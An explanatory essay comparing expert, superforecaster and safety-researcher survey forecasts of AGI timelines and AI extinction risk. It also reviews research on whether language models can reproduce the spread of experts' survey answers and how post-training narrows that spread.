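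AI Impacts asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. It asks others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Question | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
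| Every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the forecast dates for the two should be close together. In the 2024 survey the medians are 2042 and 2098, 56 years apart, and the organisers don't know why the gap is so large. An assistant that matched published authors could therefore give either date without changing whose views it matched. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' analysis of an earlier edition, recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which is less likely to mislead than either median.

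The surveys also show how much forecasts change with the date of the survey. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all of AI Impacts' 2016 questions with authors from the same two conferences, and the 50% date for AI being able to do every task moved only from 2061 to 2059. In the 2023 survey that date was 2047, but AI Impacts had expanded from two venues to six, so the population had changed too. The five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because the venues stayed the same.

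On risk, the general question in 2024 was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can push the median from one round number to the next. Wording had an effect of the same size in 2023, when the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for a version that named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, although this narrower event should have been less likely.

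Answers vary widely even within this one population. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the 2024 quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. If an assistant sampled its answers from this population, about a quarter of the researchers who asked would hear 1% or less, and another quarter would hear 25% or more.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed the wider field for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about current methods, so someone who expects a new one soon could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2035. People sometimes overlook this when they quote the result as evidence of long timelines.

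### Alignment and safety researchers

The specialists a developer would most want to match are harder to survey. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

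The risk figure is two and a half times the published authors' 10%, and wording probably doesn't explain the gap. The authors' general question had no deadline, and adding one can only lower a consistent person's estimate. The summit survey came 14 months later, so a general rise in concern may explain part of the gap, but the authors' mean had risen by only about two points over the previous year. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from who answered. People who go to a meeting on existential security have usually already decided that the danger is serious, so the self-selection problem is worst here.

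The gap in AGI dates is harder to attribute to the choice of population. The surveyed authors' date of 2042 is for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, while AGI usually means something less demanding. They also answered before the AI progress of 2025, and their dates had been moving earlier by several years at a time.

Public statements are a poor substitute for a survey. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that safety teams are overrepresented.

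Current employees of the leading companies are also scarce in proper surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, lists nine people from frontier AI companies among the 227 whose type of employer is known. AI Impacts believes its sample underrepresents them too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences whose authors it surveys.

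### The gap over extinction in 2022

The best evidence that the choice of population can greatly change forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their numbers. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups answered the same question about the same date, so differences in wording or date can't explain the eightfold gap.

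The two groups also differed over AGI. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, while AI experts gave 46%. But only five AI experts answered. By 2026 superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, but the institute had switched to a stricter definition and a much broader group of experts, so this doesn't show that a real disagreement has disappeared.

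The tournament's results don't show which group to believe about extinction. On 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress but were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public. That is a reason to prefer either group to the public, but three years of results are weak evidence of how well a forecaster can predict an event that might happen once in a century.

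Forecasts can differ even more when a developer chooses people for their opinions. The institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

Assumptions about AI progress also change the estimates, even within one group. In the 2026 panel, the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. An assistant that quotes either figure without its scenario could leave a researcher with an estimate five times too high or too low.

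### What an assistant would say

The table lists the main results. Rows with the same letter in the last column come from the same survey questions asked at the same time. Other rows differ in question wording or date as well as population.

| Whose views the assistant matches | Timing of human-level AI | Risk from AI | Comparable rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026 | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | 62% for a major harm event by 2050 | A |
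| Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, on the same condition | 70% for the same event | A |
| Public panel, 2026 | – | 35% for the same event | A |
| AI experts, 2022 | – | 3% for extinction by 2100 | B |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | – | 0.38% for extinction by 2100 | B |
| Published AI authors, December 2024 | 2042 for every task, 2098 for every occupation | 10% for extinction or disempowerment | Not comparable |
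| Safety summit attendees, February 2026 | 2033 | 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Not comparable |
| AI Digest forecasters, survey on 2025 | 2030 | – | Not comparable |
| AAAI respondents, 2025 | No date; 76% doubt that scaling will produce AGI | – | Not comparable |

Choosing between the panel's experts and its superforecasters makes little practical difference to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and no study has shown that it matters whether the experts are economists or computer scientists. The developer should worry more about how AGI is defined in the survey and how old the survey is. Choosing safety specialists could make the forecast earlier by a decade or more, but this is uncertain because nobody has recently asked them and the wider field the same question.

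The choice of population changes the forecast risk of extinction from AI severalfold. Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can agree on that whether they put the risk at 2% or 25%. But someone deciding whether to spend her career on preventing extinction or on another problem might well choose differently at 2% than at 25%.

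### A survey that could separate the causes

A better survey would ask safety researchers, researchers who publish at the large AI conferences, employees of frontier companies and superforecasters the same questions in the same month. The organisers would give each person one of two wordings at random, such as "every task" or "every occupation". They could then measure the effect of population by comparing groups that saw the same wording, and the effect of wording by comparing the two sets of answers within each group. Repeating the survey with the same people a year later would show the effect of time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, also suggests that returning to the same panel may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

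A survey comparing safety researchers with conference authors wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose half of one group and 65% of the other think an AI's honesty will wear away. With about 170 people in each group, the organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Finding 170 safety researchers who will answer is harder than finding 170 conference authors, and many safety researchers work at companies that these surveys reach poorly.

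The organisers could include the forecasts of honesty training suggested earlier and ask participants what they would conclude from particular results. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot where eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance given certain hypothetical results. For honesty, the organisers might ask how likely a model is to stay honest in real use if it passes every test after further training. If specialists and other researchers gave different answers even when told to assume the same test results, new results alone would probably not lead them to agree.

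## Whether language models can reproduce researchers' disagreement

Since surveys rarely cover narrow research questions, an assistant would usually have to predict the chosen population's answers. Social scientists already test a version of this called silicon sampling. They describe a person to a language model, have the model answer a survey as that person, and repeat this for hundreds of people. In most of these studies the model answers as members of the general public, but in a few it answers as experts.

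### An experiment with 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, used the public profiles of 277 philosophers, which included their answers to PhilPapers Survey questions. They gave each of seven language models a philosopher's university, doctorate, specialities and interests, and asked it to answer 100 of the survey's questions as that philosopher. They coded each answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). One of the models was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B they had trained further on philosophers' answers.

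| Source of the answers | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between a background trait and a view | Variation captured by six dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.71 | 34% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 30% |
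| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 29% |

The philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers, so the models' standard deviations were roughly 65% to 83% of the philosophers'. The ratio depends on how the answers are coded, and Shi and Haupt's project page gives a range of 1.8 to 3.6. Claude gave all its simulated philosophers the same answer on ten questions. GPT-5.1's answers varied slightly less than those of the older GPT-4o, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at reproducing disagreement.

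The last column comes from principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for many answers. Six dimensions captured more of the variation among the simulated philosophers than among the real ones, which suggests that the simulated ones differed in fewer independent ways. Shi and Haupt also compared which answers tended to go together, as when human physicalists tend to be atheists. Across all pairs of questions, the correlations between the best model's answers correlated at only 0.16 with those between the human answers.

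These comparisons are rough because 81% of the human answers were missing. Even a perfect imitation would score well below 1 against correlations estimated from so few people. Philosophers who post an answer may also hold firmer views than those who don't, which would exaggerate the human variance. The team ran the models at temperature 0, which removes randomness, so the models would nearly always have given identical answers for two philosophers with identical profiles.

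### Specialists who agree too much

The models exaggerated how much specialists agree with one another. Some specialities had fewer than five members among the 277, so Shi and Haupt also checked the models against the published results for all 1,785 survey respondents. In that full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, whereas the gap averaged 69 points across the models.

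Four models also portrayed philosophers of biology as much more likely than others to hold the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is essentially a living organism. The gap averaged about 43 points in the models, but among the 277 it was 11 points and not statistically significant, and the full survey reported no significant effect either. The models may have mostly matched the word "biology" with "biological". GPT-5.1 similarly linked logic specialists to logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, with a correlation of 0.89.

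GPT-5.1 seems to exaggerate the link between specialising in philosophy of religion and favouring theism, even though Shi and Haupt count this result as a match. In the full survey, 78% of philosophers of religion favoured theism, 61 points more than other philosophers. If one philosopher in ten specialised in religion, the correlation would be about 0.43, and it could not exceed about 0.61 whatever the proportion of specialists. GPT-5.1's correlation was 0.88, so it must have represented nearly all the specialists, and hardly any other philosophers, as theists.

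A language model that wrongly infers specialists' views from what they study would mislead a developer comparing specialists with all active researchers. Asked about honesty training, the model might estimate that 95% of specialists believe "the honesty wears away", just because they study how training fails.

### Why further training made the answers more uniform

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. They built 3,434 pairs from the answers of 226 philosophers, matching each real answer with its opposite. After training, the mismatch between Llama and the human philosophers in the overall strength of correlations between questions was 60% smaller. But the average variance fell by a third, and the number of questions on which every simulated philosopher gave the same answer rose from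 7 to 15.

The mathematics of DPO may explain the loss. Suppose 70% of philosophers with a given profile accept a claim and 30% reject it. If the training runs to completion, the model's odds of accepting become

$$\frac{\pi(\text{accept})}{\pi(\text{reject})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{accept})}{\pi_0(\text{reject})} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant that limits how far training can move it. Shi and Haupt set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10 and the odds grow about 4,800-fold. A model that began at even odds would end up accepting the claim practically every time. With β at 1, it would settle at 70/30. Their training run was short and probably stopped far from this limit, but it pushed in that direction. They suggest trying other values of β.

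### Physicists and philosophers of science

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science scored 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements were about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. The team had GPT-3.5-turbo imitate each physicist from a few facts, such as field and years of experience, and each philosopher from the position they had named in the debate.

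The model's average score for a statement differed from the human average by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about as well on the physicists. But the human scores varied more, with standard deviations larger than the model's by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. Human scores were often spread evenly across the scale or clustered near one end, while the model's formed a bell shape around the middle of its range.

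Pizzochero and Dellaferrera argue that the human and language model populations closely resemble each other, partly because their standard deviations overlap. This overlap is weak evidence because the human scores vary so much that almost any mid-range score would fall among them.

They also found the simulated experts more coherent than the real ones, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a 50-point scale. A person counts as coherent if their scores vary little across the statements, after reversing the scores for anti-realist statements. Someone who answered 50 to every statement would get the maximum coherence score, so some of the extra coherence may be the same loss of spread measured in another way.

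The real physicists were 4.3 points more realist than the philosophers, but the gap was only 2.3 points in the simulation. This model understated the gap between two groups, whereas Shi and Haupt's models exaggerated the differences between specialists and others, so a developer can't correct both errors with one adjustment.

### How averages can match when the spread does not

Suppose half of a field's researchers think there is a 90% chance that the honesty will wear away, and the other half think the chance is 30%. A model that answers 60% for every researcher matches the average exactly, although no researcher holds that view. This can happen with probabilities and with any scale that has a middle option, such as "too early to say". It can't happen on a yes/no question, because the share answering yes also determines the spread.

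A language model can correctly estimate the share of researchers who hold each view and still be wrong about how those views correlate. If half the field expects a model's honesty to wear away and half trusts the current honesty tests, the two halves could be the same people or entirely different people. An assistant that knew only the two shares could attribute to a researcher a pair of opinions that nobody holds together.

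Some loss of spread is built into predicting individuals. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The variance in people's answers has two parts. The first is the variation in the best guess from one description of a person to another, and the second is the disagreement among people who share a description. A model that gives its best guess for each person, based on the description it receives, reproduces only the first part. If descriptions explain 10% of the variance, even perfect best guesses would have only 32% of the standard deviation of the human answers.

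*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) supports this explanation, because models trained directly on survey answers also lost variance. These models predicted individuals' answers better than language models did, but the language models' answers were more realistically diverse.

It can't be the whole explanation for the philosophers, though. Most background traits only weakly predicted the real philosophers' views, so best guesses should probably have varied even less than the models' answers did. The models seem to have relied too heavily on the profiles and left out the disagreement among people with similar profiles. These two mistakes partly cancel in the total variance, so a model could get the total right and still be wrong about who disagrees with whom.

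### Simulated finance chiefs

People's earlier answers are more informative than their job titles. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 imitate the chief financial officers of American public companies, using 6,075 answers to a quarterly survey from 2002 to 2025. The model received facts about each company and, where possible, the officer's earlier answers, then rated the officer's optimism about the economy from 0 to 100.

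Within a typical quarter, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 75% of the standard deviation of the executives' answers. It was 90% for executives whose earlier answers the model had, but only 26% for those answering for the first time. Pooling all the years hides most of this reduction in spread, because the model's average varied more over time than the executives' did. The pooled standard deviations are close, at 16.2 and 17.6.

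A developer who knows only where alignment researchers work lacks their earlier survey answers, as the model did with first-time respondents. Those answers would probably help, but somebody must first collect them. The finance chiefs had also answered the same question before, and it is less clear how much a researcher's views on AGI timelines would reveal about her views on honesty training.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

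The assistant can estimate the whole distribution of views in one response, which models do much better than imitating individuals. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The total variation distance from the real results averaged 0.46 when the model answered as 100 imaginary people and 0.22 when it stated the percentages directly.

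Randomness didn't fix the imitations. Jang and colleagues had the model answer the same question as the same imaginary person 50 times at a normal sampling temperature, and 57% of the combinations they tested gave the same answer every time. When they told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 attempts. Varying the wording and the order of the options reduced the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above 0.22.

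A developer who wants sampled answers could therefore have the model state the percentages, then use ordinary software to pick an answer at random with those probabilities. This works only if the percentages are accurate. An error of 0.22 on American public opinion, which pollsters have studied for decades, is not much smaller than the invented gap of 0.30 between specialists and all active researchers on the honesty question, and far larger than the gap of 0.05 between AI experts and superforecasters on how much AI will matter by 2040.

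Stated percentages can also misrepresent what the model would answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, October 2026) compared the percentages models state with the probabilities they give each answer when they respond. On questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, the two measures disagreed on the most likely answer 37% of the time, averaged over Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Testing an assistant's stated percentages therefore doesn't reliably show which answers it will give when released to give single answers.

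Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions. Across six models and three sets of opinion questions, the mixture's most likely answer agreed with the model's own 96% of the time, up from 72% for the stated percentages, but the average distance from human opinion rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The mixture is therefore worse than the stated percentages for an assistant that only reports researchers' views, since its users want to know what researchers think, not what the model would answer.

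The paper also shows how a model can score well without knowing much. One model's stated percentages matched Mongolia's answers better than those of all but one of the 66 countries and regions surveyed, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread nearly evenly, and the models tended to state percentages that were slightly too even. In the invented honesty table, a model that knew nothing about either group and gave each of the three answers a third would be 0.37 away from the specialists but only 0.13 away from all active researchers, so it would appear to match the wider discipline fairly well.

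### What post-training does to variety

After a language model learns to predict text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. If this training rewards the single best answer, the model gets the most reward by always giving that answer. Jang and colleagues measured the effect of post-training on OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a copy from every stage. On five simple tasks with known target distributions, the model's average distance from the target was 0.24 before post-training. It rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

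More training doesn't in itself make a model sample worse. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on computer code and other ordinary text sampled about as well as the original (0.17 against 0.20), while the version trained to follow instructions did far worse (0.54). The models compared here had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, but Jang and colleagues found the same kind of collapse in larger instruction-trained models.

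Combining models from different companies may not restore the variety of views. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. The models' scores varied less than those of the 5,171 adults in the comparison group.

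Developers can instead train for the distribution itself. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as predicting one person's survey responses or drawing numbers at random. They trained models to give high probability to the answers that occurred. If 70% of the answers are A and the model gives A probability q, its average loss is

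$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when q is exactly 0.7. This training therefore rewards the right share, where DPO with a small β rewards exaggerating the majority.

When the team applied the method to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the resulting models were the best calibrated in 9 of 15 comparisons with the original and instruction-trained versions. *Spectrum Tuning* also reports that they often matched the distributions in unfamiliar datasets better than either version did. Those datasets included World Values Survey questions, preferences between chatbots and choices of flights, but the main comparisons didn't include a survey of researchers. The DPO experiment did use experts' views, but DPO isn't designed to match the share of experts who hold each view. Neither result shows that distributional training would work for alignment researchers.

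### Recalling a survey instead of predicting one

A model may score well on a published survey because its training data included the results. PhilPapers published its 2020 results before GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed, and the 277 philosophers' answers were on public web pages. Recall would have made the imitations more accurate, so it can't explain why they were too uniform. It could explain some of their successes, such as portraying most philosophers of religion as theists.

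Pizzochero and Dellaferrera chose GPT-3.5-turbo because it came out before they published their survey. GPT-5-nano came out afterwards, so its training data could have included the survey results, but its error was almost the same. Recall therefore doesn't seem to have reduced its error much, although a small model may not have memorised the results.

Graham and colleagues had a stronger safeguard. The survey's organisers never publish individual executives' answers, and their university's contract with OpenAI keeps the data out of training. The published quarterly averages could still have been in the model's training data, so the safeguard protects comparisons between individuals better than comparisons over time.

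The Pew results are public too, so the error of 0.22 may be lower than it would be on new questions. Jang and colleagues warn that accuracy could fall for populations that the training data covers poorly, and that nobody can check this in advance without real answers.

If a good survey exists, it is better for an assistant to recall it and quote it with its date than to guess at researchers' views. But a model's success on famous surveys doesn't show that it could predict opinion on questions where there is no survey to recall.

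### A test with unpublished polls

A fair test needs questions that nobody has asked before. The organisers could write about 40 on honesty training and related subjects, put them to random samples of specialists and of all active researchers, and keep the results secret until the models have been tested. They would ask several models to estimate what percentage of each group chose each answer. They would also collect single answers to each question many times, because the two methods can give different results. They should run one round without web search and another with it, to separate what a model learned in training from what it can find online.

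For each question, the organisers would measure the distance between every prediction and every group's real answers. The most useful comparison is between a model's prediction for specialists and the real answers of both specialists and the wider discipline. If the prediction is no closer to the specialists' answers, specifying specialists has made no difference, and the assistant shouldn't claim to report their views. The organisers could score a count of published papers in the same way, to see whether the model has merely reproduced the literature.

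The scores need baselines. An even split across the answers shows how well a model could do with no knowledge. Researchers' own guesses about their colleagues are a harder standard but a beatable one, since NLP researchers misjudged support for scaling by 30 percentage points. Chance limits the score of even a model that predicts the true split. If that split is 70/20/10 and 50 specialists reply, the model would be about 0.07 away from the poll on average. With 200 replies, the distance would be about 0.03.

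Forty questions would be enough to detect a moderate advantage. If a model beats researchers' guesses by 0.05 on average, and the advantage typically varies by 0.1 from question to question, about 31 questions give an 80% chance of detecting it. The organisers should include some questions on which they expect the two groups to differ, because otherwise a model that always predicts the same answers for both groups would look accurate. Each respondent should answer several questions so that the organisers can check the correlations between answers as well as the share of respondents who give each answer.

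Survey organisers could publish half their results and keep the other half for testing later models. A model might pass when tested on the views of all active researchers but fail on those of specialists, because there is less text about specialists to learn from. Its developer could then let it give clearly labelled estimates of the wider discipline's views, and have it report specialists' views only where a survey exists.
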